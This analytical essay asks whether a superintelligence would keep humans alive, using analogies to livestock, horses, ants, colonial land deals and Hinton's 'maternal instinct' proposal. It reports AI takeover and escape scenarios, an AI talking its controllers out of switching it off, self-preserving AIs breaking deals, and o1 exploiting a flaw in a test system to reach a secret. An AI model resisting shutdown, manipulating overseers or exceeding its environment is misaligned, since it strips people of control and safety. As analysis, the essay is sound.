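Farm animals, by contrast, are numerous but often live badly. The chicken is the most numerous bird in history, and cattle have flourished in number while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in Poland in 1627. But a chicken bred for meat typically lives about six weeks, often in a crowded shed. If machines used people the way people use chickens, humanity would survive, but in conditions so bad that extinction would be better for nearly everyone. Pessimists who discuss only extinction leave out this possibility.

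Pets are the optimists' favourite example. Steve Wozniak once feared a future run by robots, but by 2015 he hoped that they would keep people as pets. ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* quotes him as saying that machines will be clever enough to realise they need us. He had started feeding his dog filet steak and chicken every night because he wanted to treat others as he hoped to be treated. Snyder (2015), reporting the same event for Fortune, adds that the machines will know they have to keep nature, and that humans are part of nature. Elon Musk used nearly the same comparison as a warning, saying that a superintelligence would treat people like pet Labradors.

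Neither of Wozniak's reasons is strong. People know they depend on nature but are still destroying much of it. Most owners don't need their dogs and treat them well out of fondness. Even a loved dog has no say in where it lives, whether it has puppies or when a vet puts it down. American shelters kill hundreds of thousands of unwanted dogs and cats every year.

Machines might instead keep people on a reserve. The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan has described this scenario but does not predict it. In a separate work, *Humans Need Not Apply* (2016), he dismisses the intelligent machines of films as a fantasy and treats AI as the latest stage of automation.

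Mountain gorillas show what a successful reserve looks like. According to Information Matters, they almost died out in the 1980s, but conservation brought their number back to around 1,000. Tourists help pay for this, and a permit to spend an hour with the gorillas in Rwanda costs $1,500. It is one of the best things people have done for another species. But a machine that did the same for us could let more than 99.9 percent of humanity die and still consider it a success. Conservationists mostly protect species, whereas people facing a superintelligence would also care about surviving as individuals.

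### Predators, invaders and neighbours

Powerful species often live alongside weaker ones for a very long time. Lions, for example, haven't wiped out zebras, and many lions would starve if they did. A team led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, argues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) that this is the wrong comparison for AI. A predator needs its prey, but the team doubts that a superintelligence would need people.

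Some writers think invasive species are a better model than predators and prey for how AI could affect humans. Predator and prey live in different ways, but developers explicitly design AI to do what people do. When an invader has large advantages, the native species tends to end up with a smaller role, if it survives at all. In Britain, landowners began releasing American grey squirrels in the 1870s. Without intending to, the greys have displaced native red squirrels by competing with them for food and carrying a virus that kills them. There are now more than two million greys and only a few hundred thousand reds.

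The lion is a less reassuring example than it seems, because a predator's need for its prey protects the prey only when the predator has nothing else to eat. The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. It also ate lizards and rats, so it didn't starve as the birds ran out and could keep hunting them.

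The invasion model also has weaknesses. Most species that people carry to new places do little damage. The biodiversity panel counted more than 37,000 introduced species in 2023 and classed about a tenth of them as harmful. Ecologists tend to study an invader only once it has become a problem, so the best-studied cases are not typical. Squirrels also compete for food, whereas an accountant replaced by an AI loses income, which a government could replace by taxing the machine's earnings and paying her a pension. The comparison becomes much closer if machines also outbid people for land and energy, or if they gain control of the government that would pay the pension.

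Optimists who expect powerful agents to settle into cooperation, avoidance or indifference point out that most species get along in one of these ways. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and leave the young alone, apparently because rodents are easier to catch among the herds. Beekeepers look after bees. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but people mostly swim somewhere else. Hardly anybody thinks about plankton. These optimists add that greater ability makes it easier to avoid or cooperate with a rival as well as to destroy it, so a superintelligence need not be more likely to choose destruction.

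Indifference is probably the most common relation between species, but that is a poor guide to how machines would treat people, because most species barely meet. People are indifferent to most deep-sea creatures because they want nothing from the places where those creatures live. They have treated animals much worse when those animals lived on good farmland or threatened livestock, as bison and wolves did in North America. Machines would have more reason for conflict with people than people have with deep-sea creatures, because people occupy the most useful land on Earth, run the power stations and can switch machines off.

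People have sometimes gone from avoiding a rival species to eradicating it once they were able to, because eradication can end the problem for good. The screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat living cattle, and for generations American ranchers could only check their herds and treat the wounds. In the 1950s scientists learned to breed and release sterile males, and by 2006 governments had cleared the fly from North America and most of Central America. It has since spread back north, but nobody proposes living with it again.

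Bees are the optimists' best example, since about three-quarters of the leading food crops yield more when bees or other animals pollinate them. But even among bees, people mostly protect the species they know they need. Beekeepers look after honeybees, while many of the roughly 20,000 wild species get little help. The rusty patched bumblebee, once common in the American Midwest and Northeast, had disappeared from nearly nine-tenths of its range by the time the United States legally protected it in 2017.

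Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about deals between people and AI. If an AI needs human help and can't yet overpower anyone, both sides may gain from a deal. But an AI with the goal of preserving itself would have reason to keep the deal only until it could do without us. They therefore want developers either not to build superintelligent agents or to make them safe by design first.

### Servants too useful to remove

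In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book on the generation growing up with AI, the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that machines would have little reason to get rid of people. Computers do best in cold, dry places, so space would suit them better than Earth. Earth's attraction is its people and the materials they dig up. Stock imagines a moderately clever AI planning to make people its servants while letting them think the machines serve them. It would have people build power stations, make advanced chips, mine rare earths and carry microphones everywhere. People already do all of this, often late into the night, and he considers them cheap labour.

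This is funny and partly true. It also gives machines a selfish reason to leave people alone, so it doesn't require anyone to solve alignment. But that reason lasts only as long as human labour is cheaper than the alternative, just as draught horses were useful only until tractors replaced them. Stock himself describes such an alternative. He thinks removing humanity would be trivial for a superintelligence that wanted to. It would wait a hundred years while people trained robots to do all human work and came to depend on machines for everything. Then it would switch itself off, and the world would go dark. By then the robots could also do the mining, so people would no longer be useful when they were easiest to remove.

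His claim about space has a similar gap. A machine that preferred space would still have to start on Earth, and it might use much of the planet to leave. It could also take both Earth and space, just as people live mainly on land but also overfish the sea.

Being useful would not guarantee that the servants lived well, either. An AI that valued people only for their work would have no reason to look after children, the old or the sick beyond what kept the workers working. Farmers generally give a dairy cow good feed and veterinary care while she produces milk, and send her to slaughter when her yield drops.

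### Chickens and rights

If usefulness is a poor protection for weaker minds, their treatment depends largely on whether powerful minds come to care about them for their own sake. Geoffrey Hinton raised this in October 2026 at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, he said that we think we are more intelligent than chickens and therefore don't consider them worthy of rights. He also questioned whether intelligence should decide who deserves more rights, since humans may soon not be the most intelligent.

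People do not follow the rule Hinton describes. Jotautaitė and colleagues cite research in which most adults would save a human stranger before a chimpanzee, even if the human was equally or less intelligent. People are loyal to their own kind and often use intelligence as the excuse. Neither rule would help us if machines adopted it, because machines that ranked everyone by intelligence would rank us about as low as we rank chickens, and machines loyal to their own kind would put other machines first.

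A little evidence supports the second possibility. When Jotautaitė and colleagues gave language models dilemmas about whom to save, the models often chose one human over several animals. But when a human and an animal had equal mental abilities, the models showed no preference for the human, and when the animal was more capable, they tended to save the animal. The researchers tentatively conclude that the models weigh mental capacity rather than species. Weighing lives this way would benefit chimpanzees, but it would be worse for people living alongside a superintelligence. These results are questionnaire answers from models released in 2025 or earlier, and they may be a poor guide to how a later system would act.

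The same study, which bears on whether concern for animals grows with ability, tested 17 models on about a thousand statements that treat animals as things to use, such as a remark about the softness of a pigskin jacket. On average the models recognised 86 percent of the statements as speciesist, or discriminating by species, but judged only 34 percent to be morally wrong. More capable models were no more likely to condemn the statements. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet condemned 30, 19 and 21 percent. Many people see nothing wrong with leather, so a low score needn't mean that a model has bad values, and it partly reflects choices the developers made in training. The results do show that a model can understand a moral complaint without agreeing with it.

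Human history offers evidence on both sides. Britain outlawed cruelty to cattle, horses and sheep in 1822, and many countries followed with broader laws. The European Union banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012. Learning more about animals has sometimes led directly to concern for them. After a review of about 300 studies found strong evidence that octopuses and crabs can feel, Britain added them and their relatives to its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act in 2022. The Act requires a committee to consider their welfare, but it doesn't ban boiling lobsters alive.

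Over the same period, people have learned to farm animals on a scale that was impossible in 1822. World meat production grew about fivefold between 1961 and the early 2020s, roughly twice as fast as the human population. Scientists know far more about chickens than they did two generations ago, and the industry has used much of that knowledge to make the birds grow faster. People also don't necessarily become kinder to animals as they grow up and learn more. Jotautaitė and colleagues describe a study in which adults favoured humans over animals considerably more than children did.

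People seem to protect animals most readily when they have to give up little to do so. Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century, and the worldwide ban on commercial whaling took effect only in 1986, when whales were scarce and other oils had replaced most whale products. The language models' answers follow a similar pattern, presumably learned from people. They condemned 49 percent of the statements about fur, which most people can easily do without, but only 28 percent of those about meat.

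An optimist can argue that if kindness spreads when it requires little sacrifice, a superintelligence with the energy of a whole solar system could look after eight billion people using a tiny fraction of its resources. This is one of the better arguments for hope, but it depends on the superintelligence caring about people at least a little. People in rich countries could afford to end factory farming, yet they eat more meat than people in poor countries.

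The steak Wozniak's dog ate came from a steer that somebody had killed. People had as much power over the dog as over the steer, and neither animal could influence how it was treated. People treated them differently because they felt differently about dogs and cattle. We can't infer from this comparison how a superintelligence would feel about humans, or whether it would feel anything. But unlike cattle, which had no part in shaping human feelings, people are at least trying to shape what their machines will want.

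## Ants, horses and whether machines would trade with people

A machine that cared nothing for people might still keep them around if it gained from trading with them. David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, published in 1817, seems to offer a reason to expect such gains. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. Some optimists infer that people will always have something to sell, however capable machines become.

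Yudkowsky thinks this inference is badly wrong, but he gives a clear example of the principle itself. Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, and Freedonia makes both faster.

| | 10 hotdogs | 15 buns | 30 of each, without trade | 30 of each, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

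When the two countries trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and only 15 hotdogs, then swaps 30 of the buns for 15 hotdogs from Sylvania, which makes 45 hotdogs and no buns. This saves time because Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it needs for one hotdog, whereas Sylvania could make only 1.5. Both gain at any exchange rate between those figures, and here the rate is two buns per hotdog.

Opportunity cost is what you give up by doing one thing instead of another. People and machines can have different opportunity costs however large the gap in their abilities grows. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that people are limited by time and AI by computing power, and that this difference is enough for people to keep a role in the economy.

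### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem compares trading with being left alone. The calculation assumes that both countries will continue to exist and keep what they own, so the table leaves out the possibility that Freedonia invades Sylvania and takes over its kitchens.

*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* predicts that human wages will hold up, but its author agrees with a reader who points out that comparative advantage guarantees people work without guaranteeing that the work will pay for food.

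*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives a numerical example of the missing option. Suppose you need 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. You make a video and trade it to the AI for two hamburgers. This saves you 10,000 joules and the AI 10, so you are both better off. But the AI would gain far more by taking your energy supply, because it could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules you spent on one.

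The essay adds that if you made a hundred videos a day and the world lasted one day, the AI would try to rob you even with one chance in fifty thousand of success. That claim is too strong, because a day's trade saves the AI 1,000 joules and a successful robbery brings it a million. If a failed robbery loses the AI only that trade, it needs at least a one in a thousand chance of success. Even that threshold gives you little protection, though the AI would want better odds if failure meant being switched off.

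The essay gives several reasons why strong countries don't usually rob weak ones. Hardly any country is better at everything, let alone by such a margin. Much of a country's wealth lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invasion damages. Governments also dislike risk and have to persuade their own citizens. A machine might face none of these obstacles.

### Trading with ants

People often answer the hope that machines would trade with us by saying that we don't trade with ants. They reason that ants have nothing we want, and that if they did we could just take it. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this is wrong about ants. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, drive other insects off crops, dig tunnels and carry glue to cracks that people can't reach. Farmers have used them against pests since about 400 AD. We couldn't get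 most of this work by force, since killing the ants would leave us with only their dirt and a few crumbs.

Ants would also be cheap to employ. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar, and Grace guesses that $5 would tempt them away from foraging. She estimates that they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for that money, based on how fast a colony of meat ants strips a small carcass, while an American cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

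We can't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return. They may also lack the memory to keep a promise. Both sides would gain if ants could understand even a crude message, such as that leaving the kitchen means a plate of honey in the garden and staying means poison. Machines and people can already talk to each other, so the usual reason for not trading with ants doesn't apply to them.

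Grace doesn't conclude that people are safe, because ants can do many things that we can't, whereas machines will probably be able to do everything we can eventually. But she points out that this need not happen as soon as machines become very powerful, so people might have niche uses for a while. She adds that even people with no skills can offer to stay out of the machines' way.

Language may matter less than she suggests. An ant that understood English still couldn't find out whether a foreign navy was building submarines, and a superintelligence might want things done that are equally far beyond us. We would also have less use for ants if we could build reliable robots of their size, and a superintelligence could presumably build better replacements for people. It would have reason to trade with people to get them out of its way only while removing them was harder than trading.

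### What happened to working horses

Horses understood people well enough to work for them, but their numbers still collapsed. American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920, 14.5 million in 1940, 7.8 million in 1950 and under 3.4 million in 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to census figures in Southeast AgNet (2026). A 1943 study in the South found that using a tractor instead of mules cut operating costs per acre by up to half for some jobs.

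Much of the decline occurred because farmers bred too few foals to replace the animals that died, but slaughter played a growing part. From 1948 to 1958, the number of horses and mules killed at federally inspected plants for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, equaled about 40 percent of the decline.

Working animals lasted longest in parts of the South where labour was cheap and a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco couldn't afford a tractor. In 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still used working animals worked them for fewer than ten days in the year.

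Horses always kept a comparative advantage in some job, such as planting a small field, where they fell least far short of a tractor. But they had to eat, and around 1915 more than a fifth of America's harvested cropland grew feed for horses and mules. Once farmers had tractors, they could use that land to grow other crops to sell.

Pessimists see a warning in what happened to horses. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the remaining horses survive mostly because people like them. This fits the figures in Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*, which show that the number of horses, mules and donkeys in America reached its low point in the 1970s and then slowly recovered, long after most farmers had stopped ploughing with them. The website adds that a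 similar fall in the human population, of more than 80 percent, would be the worst thing that has ever happened. It also says that far fewer horses would be left if somebody sold artificial ones that were cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride.

On this view, people would survive only if they stayed useful to a superintelligence or if it cared about them. According to the website, neither is likely, because a superintelligence could rearrange our matter and energy into something more useful to it.

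*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* replies that people are unlikely to share the horse's fate, because they will own the AIs and spend much of what they earn from them on things other people make. Horses did not own tractors or decide how many foals to have. The difference is real, but it lasts only as long as the machines respect their owners' claims.

### When being useful is enough

The horse's fate suggests a general condition. Suppose a powerful party doesn't care about a weaker being, owes it nothing and can remove it at no cost. It will keep the being only if

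Y > U + R

where Y is the value each year of what the being produces, U is the cost of its upkeep, and R is what the other resources it occupies would bring in if the powerful party put them to their best other use. Y can't be higher than the cost of the cheapest substitute. As Yudkowsky says, you can't sell a billionaire an Oreo for $77, however much he would enjoy it, if he can get one for less elsewhere.

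A machine might employ a woman to maintain its computers. Her food, water and heating would take 30 units of energy a year, and doing the work some other way would take 100. The machine could also generate 90 units a year by covering the land she lives on with solar panels. Between her upkeep and the lost solar power, keeping her would use up 120 units a year, so the machine would be 20 units better off without her, even though her upkeep takes less energy than her work saves. If robots could do her job for 40 units, the machine would be 80 units a year better off without her.

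She has two possible defences. She and her neighbours might be able to do so much damage that removing them would not be worth it. Or she might own the land under laws that the machine obeys. Then the 90 units no longer count against her, because she can rent out part of the land and live on the rent even if nobody wants her work.

### Furs and farmland

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the settlement of the Americas. He says comparative advantage never implied that Europeans would get richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because the land could be worth more to settlers than anything its owners would make or do for them. Others who share his conclusion have gone further, saying Europeans didn't trade much with Native Americans.

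That is wrong. The economic historian Ann Carlos describes a fur trade that the French began and the English Hudson's Bay Company joined after receiving its royal charter in 1670, and a deerskin market centred on the Appalachians. Around Hudson Bay, native people did all the hunting and trapping, and the company's managers bartered for the furs. For a time, Massachusetts even accepted wampum (native shell beads) as legal money.

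But the fur trade flourished where the land was of little use to farmers. The best pelts came from places with severe winters, and the company had good reason to want native hunters to stay there. In the condition above, Y was high and R was low.

Where settlers did want the land, they often bought it at first. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2021) finds that by 1790 the new federal government had decided that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. The government had little money and no standing army, and the native nations arguably had the stronger forces. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that it would always be cheaper, and more just, to send troops against intruding settlers than to fight an Indian war for them.

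This changed as the balance of power shifted. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, and railway companies wanted land as well. Carlos and colleagues describe how treaty terms became harsher and how the government broke or renegotiated many treaties, usually to shrink native territory further. In 1851 and 1852, officials signed eighteen treaties in California that would have left native nations about 8.5 million acres, but the Senate rejected them and kept them secret until 1905. Native communities in Michigan fared better, probably because settlers wanted their land less, and only 651 of roughly 8,000 people moved west.

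Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, turned this pattern into an economic model. In The American Conservative's summary, settlers and Native Americans fought or bargained depending on which cost less. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. The United States then built up a standing army during its war with Mexico, and battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. So trade was extensive, as Yudkowsky's critics say, but it didn't protect Native Americans' land once taking it cost less than bargaining for it.

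### Sunlight for the Earth

Land on Earth might matter less to a superintelligence that had the whole solar system. Some people who want AI to advance as fast as possible argue that machines would therefore leave Earth alone.

Yudkowsky answers with a calculation. The Earth's radius, r, is about 6,400 kilometres, and its distance from the Sun, d, is about 150 million kilometres, so it intercepts r²/4d² of the Sun's output, or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. A machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that share of the output by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, which he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that is $77. Arnault wouldn't send you $77 just because he can afford it, and Yudkowsky argues that a machine likewise wouldn't spare the sunlight just because it could.

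An obvious reply is that Arnault does give money away. One estimate puts his charitable gifts at around $100 million, which is more than a million times $77. If saving the Earth would take so little of a machine's resources, even one that cared about people only slightly would do it, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that superintelligences might care that much.

Yudkowsky agrees that a machine could easily save us if it wanted to. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone, and far more sunlight than that falls on the Earth. But he answers that the argument depends almost entirely on the machine wanting to save us, and very little on the size of the solar system. Somebody would have to make the machine care, and he thinks nobody knows how. It is also unlikely to choose by chance to spend its resources on us, just as Arnault is unlikely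 to choose any particular $77 gift. He could afford only about two billion of them, and there are many more than two billion things he could spend $77 on.

This defeats the argument from the size of the solar system. It is less convincing as an argument that AI would not care even slightly about people, because developers train AI on human writing, so humans are hardly a random item among the things it might care about. But slight concern might not help people much, because a machine could value something about human minds and decide that the best way to have more of it was to fill the solar system with chips that imitate part of a brain.

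The calculation also understates what a machine would give up to save us. A machine that already had everything else would give up only half a billionth of its income by sparing the Earth, but a new superintelligence would have to start on Earth.

These arguments assume a machine that would try to capture all the sunlight it can. Yudkowsky expects such a machine because companies train AI to be persistent. He argues that if a model escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its maker would consider it a failure and build another. He cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program to get a secret text, but the program had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and made it output the text. By contrast, HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex, was trained only to win, yet it tends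 to dawdle once a win is assured, and its developers had trouble making it finish games quickly.

### Contracts and property for machines

If trade protects people only when their property is secure, the law might help. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them, which companies already have. The proposal is meant to protect people, so it doesn't depend on whether machines can suffer.

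Under present law an AI belongs to its developer, who will want to delete or retrain it if its goals are wrong. An AI capable of resisting therefore has a reason to strike first, which gives people a reason to strike before it does. Salib and Goldstein use these illustrative payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

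Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. A peace treaty wouldn't solve this, because if one side broke it, nobody would be left to enforce it in court.

Courts can, however, enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine formula. Suppose each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has made more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, and an attack would have ended the trade. Salib and Goldstein add that studies linking trade with peace outnumber those finding the opposite by about two to one. But those studies cover trade between people, where neither side could do all of the other's work.

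The proposal depends on people having something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein describe when people won't. An AI short of computer chips may gladly hire people, who don't need chips to live. But people do use energy, so an AI short of it will do better to seize the power stations and let people "starve in the dark".

Their calculation also depends on the machine's patience. They leave out discounting (counting later gains for less) and say that including it would generally just require more deals. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each deal is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. A machine that saw more than one chance in 1,667 of trade ending before the next deal would do better to attack. This limit allows a discount of about 20 percent a year if there is a deal every day, but only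 0.06 percent if there is one deal a year.

The fixed prize of 5,000 is a bigger problem, because a conqueror can keep using what it takes for as long as trade would have lasted. If the machine would get more from our resources than from trading with us, a longer future makes attacking more attractive. The woman who looks after the computers is in this situation, and giving the machine a bank account doesn't change that.

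Salib and Goldstein accept that rights won't restrain a machine that could win with little loss and no risk. Their argument concerns machines of middling power, which could do great harm but might lose a war or wreck much of what they were fighting over. Without rights, they argue, such a machine would attack anyway, so at worst rights delay the conflict. This follows from the payoffs they chose. If a machine of middling power might have stayed peaceful without rights, granting rights that let it grow rich could make matters worse. To limit the danger, Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves, and would punish those that use their wealth to become more dangerous.

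Courts can punish a machine only if they can still make it obey. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure property without a vote, because a government that robbed them would lose their business. But the stronger side may want the land more than the business, as happened with the Cherokee. They ran productive farms in Georgia and took their case to the American courts, and in 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory. By then people had found gold there. Within a few years, the US Army marched the Cherokee who were still in Georgia to what is now Oklahoma.

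## The mother and baby comparison

Contracts and courts restrain a machine only while it would lose something by defying them. Geoffrey Hinton wants machines that would protect people even if nobody could force them to. Since August 2025 he has proposed giving AI "maternal instincts", so that it cares about people as a mother cares about her baby.

Hinton put the idea forward at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, and was still arguing for it at the Starmus festival in October 2026. He doesn't present it as a finished plan. In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he said he had held the view for only a few months and that others had thought of it first. According to BetaKit, he told an audience in Toronto in 2026 that it was "the best I can do here, so far".

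### Hinton's argument

Put together from these talks, the argument runs:

1. AI agents will become much more intelligent than people, and almost any goal will give them a reason to stay in existence and gain control.
2. People won't be able to force such agents to obey.
3. So people will be safe only if the agents don't want to take over.
4. There is one known case of a much less intelligent being controlling a much more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, and it works because evolution made the mother care.
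5. People could build machines that care about them in this way, more than the machines care about themselves.
6. Such machines wouldn't remove their own care, even if they could rewrite their code.

Hinton rejects the idea of AI as an obedient assistant. He told Zhao that technology executives imagine themselves as the captain in *Star Trek*, who says "make it so" and takes the credit while a cleverer assistant does the work. He thinks this is hopeless once the assistant is far more intelligent than its boss. He thinks an off switch wouldn't help, because the machine could persuade whoever controlled the switch that using it would cut the electricity and starve the world. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton compared this to an adult bribing a three-year-old with candy. Unlike an assistant, which is safe only while somebody can control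 it, a good mother is safe even though her baby can't make her do anything.

Hinton has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but expects more powerful AI to come anyway because it is so useful. ABC Color reports that at Starmus he compared AI to a tiger cub that people will not get rid of.

In the last step of his argument, Hinton says that a mother woken by crying may long for sleep but wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows her baby would suffer. This is sound up to a point, since an agent has to judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now.

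But care can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it, as it can in postnatal depression. Further training might weaken a machine's care, or the machine might design a successor and fail to pass the care on. Many mothers with postnatal depression seek treatment, partly for the baby's sake, and a machine might do the same if it noticed in time that its care was fading.

Hinton claims only that most of the machines would keep their maternal instincts. If one went rogue, he expects the others to control it. That requires the caring machines to be stronger together than the rogue, and to find out what it is doing before it does much harm.

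### How much control a baby has

The comparison offers a model of safe dependence, but "control" is too strong a word for the baby's influence over its mother. Its crying gets her up at night, but it has no say in where the family lives or whether she has another child, and she will have it vaccinated even if it screams. She treats the crying as evidence of what the baby needs and then acts on her own judgement.

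Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, draws on the writer Brian Christian, who stresses that a good carer often goes against what someone wants in the moment for the sake of their life as a whole. Rousse also takes from the psychologist Alison Gopnik the idea that good care supports the other person's growing independence. In Hinton's picture, people never grow up as human babies do. According to one of his slides in Toronto, the machines should want us to realise our "full but rather limited potential".

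Rousse worries that the wrong kind of care would spoil people. If a machine settled every choice and drafted every difficult letter, people would lose chances to work out what matters to them, commit themselves without guarantees, and learn to keep their promises. He thinks this would be worse than forgetting how to run the power stations. Hinton could fairly reply that a really good mother would see the danger and hold back, but a machine like that would be much harder to specify than one that keeps everybody fed.

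A machine mother would also have to care for eight billion people who disagree with each other. Hinton is impatient with talk of aligning AI with human values because people's values conflict, and he compares it to drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles. His own proposal has the same problem. A mother can't tell from maternal instinct which of two quarrelling children is right, and a machine that cared equally about both sides in a war would still have to decide who got the land.

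### What Li and LeCun answered

Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision and a longtime friend of Hinton's, spoke at Ai4 the day after him. According to Egan, she called the proposal "the wrong way to frame it" and said nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. This is a good objection to living as a pampered infant, but Li was talking about AI as a powerful tool, and Hinton's proposal is for the case where AI stops being one.

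Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, welcomed the idea as "a simplified version" of his own. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes him on "objective-driven AI", a design in which a machine can act only to complete objectives people give it, within hardwired guardrails. The two main guardrails are submission to humans and empathy, and LeCun would add many simple ones, such as not running people over. He compares these guardrails to animal instincts.

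Hinton and LeCun agree that builders should put the drives in deliberately. But they agree on less than LeCun suggests, because Hinton expects submission to fail. LeCun's machine would also need a rule for cases where its two main guardrails conflict, such as when one person orders it to hurt another.

Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, proposed at the same conference that people build collaborative relationships with AI instead of trying to instil values in it. If the machine didn't care about people, such relationships would be no more secure than trade.

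### Why mothers care, and when they stop

Maternal care evolved because mothers who gave it left more surviving descendants. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping relatives will spread:

rB > C

Here C is what the helper loses in future offspring, B is what the relative gains, and r is their genetic relatedness, which is one half for a mother and her child. Evolution therefore favours a mother's sacrifice when her baby gains more than twice what she loses.

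The same arithmetic limits a mother's care. Suppose another month of nursing would add 3 units to a baby's prospects and take 4 from those of the mother's next baby. She is equally related to both, so evolution favours weaning. The baby is only half as related to a full sibling as to itself, so the loss of 4 counts as 2 for the baby, and evolution favours a baby that demands more milk. The biologist Robert Trivers called this parent-offspring conflict.

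*Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* recounts an argument from *Mother Nature* (1999), by the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, that a human mother's commitment to each child is more conditional than that of other great apes. Other great apes raise one infant at a time until it can feed itself, while a human mother often has several dependent children at once and must divide her efforts between them.

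Sometimes a mother abandons or kills her baby. In eighteenth-century Paris, parents left thousands of babies a year at the foundling hospital, where most of them died. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* concludes that in humans, unlike most animals, mothers kill infants more often than anyone else. It attributes this to the length and difficulty of raising a child, and to poverty that left mothers few alternatives. Contraception, abortion and institutions for unwanted children have since made such killings rare. Hinton told Zhao that mothers want the best even for a disabled child who will never be as clever as they are. Most do, but Hrdy documents many societies in which mothers were more likely to abandon babies born sick or deformed.

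*Revisiting Infanticide in Non‐Human Primates* counts fatal neglect as infanticide. Many pessimists expect something closer to neglect than to murder from a superintelligence.

Optimists can answer that mothers mostly fail when they are poor, exhausted or alone, and that a superintelligence would be none of these. This seems right about a machine that already has plenty of resources, but a new machine competing with rivals for chips and electricity would be more like a mother with too many children and too little food.

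Maternal care also favours a mother's own young. Hrdy's early research was on langur monkeys in India. *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors’ Progeny by Replacement Mates* describes how males who took over a troop killed nursing infants that were unlikely to be their own. *A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free‐Ranging Dog* cites a survey in which females had also killed other mothers' young in 89 of 289 mammal species, more probably to keep resources for their own offspring than to eat them. A machine that had maternal feelings towards one company or country might be very dangerous to everyone else.

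### What could make a machine care

Maternal feeling can extend beyond kin, so it matters less than it seems that a machine has no genes in common with people. Kinship explains why the feeling evolved, and that reason doesn't apply to a machine, but adoptive parents love children who aren't related to them. Even virgin female mice can start to look after pups after meeting them repeatedly.

AI builders would need to reproduce the mechanism behind maternal care, and in mammals that mechanism is delicate. The hormone oxytocin helps make pups attractive to a rodent mother instead of repellent. *Oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens shell* (Witchey, Haupt and Caldwell, 2024) describes mice that lack the oxytocin receptor and abandon their first litters. *A fine line between attack and care* (Rigney, 2024) reports that in virgin voles the same oxytocin pathways regulate both caring for pups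 and attacking them.

The philosopher Paul Thagard, cited by TechCentral.ie, objects that maternal instincts are tied to chemistry and physiology that machines lack. Something other than hormones might have the same effect, just as aeroplanes fly without feathers. But nobody understands maternal love as well as the engineers who designed wings understood lift.

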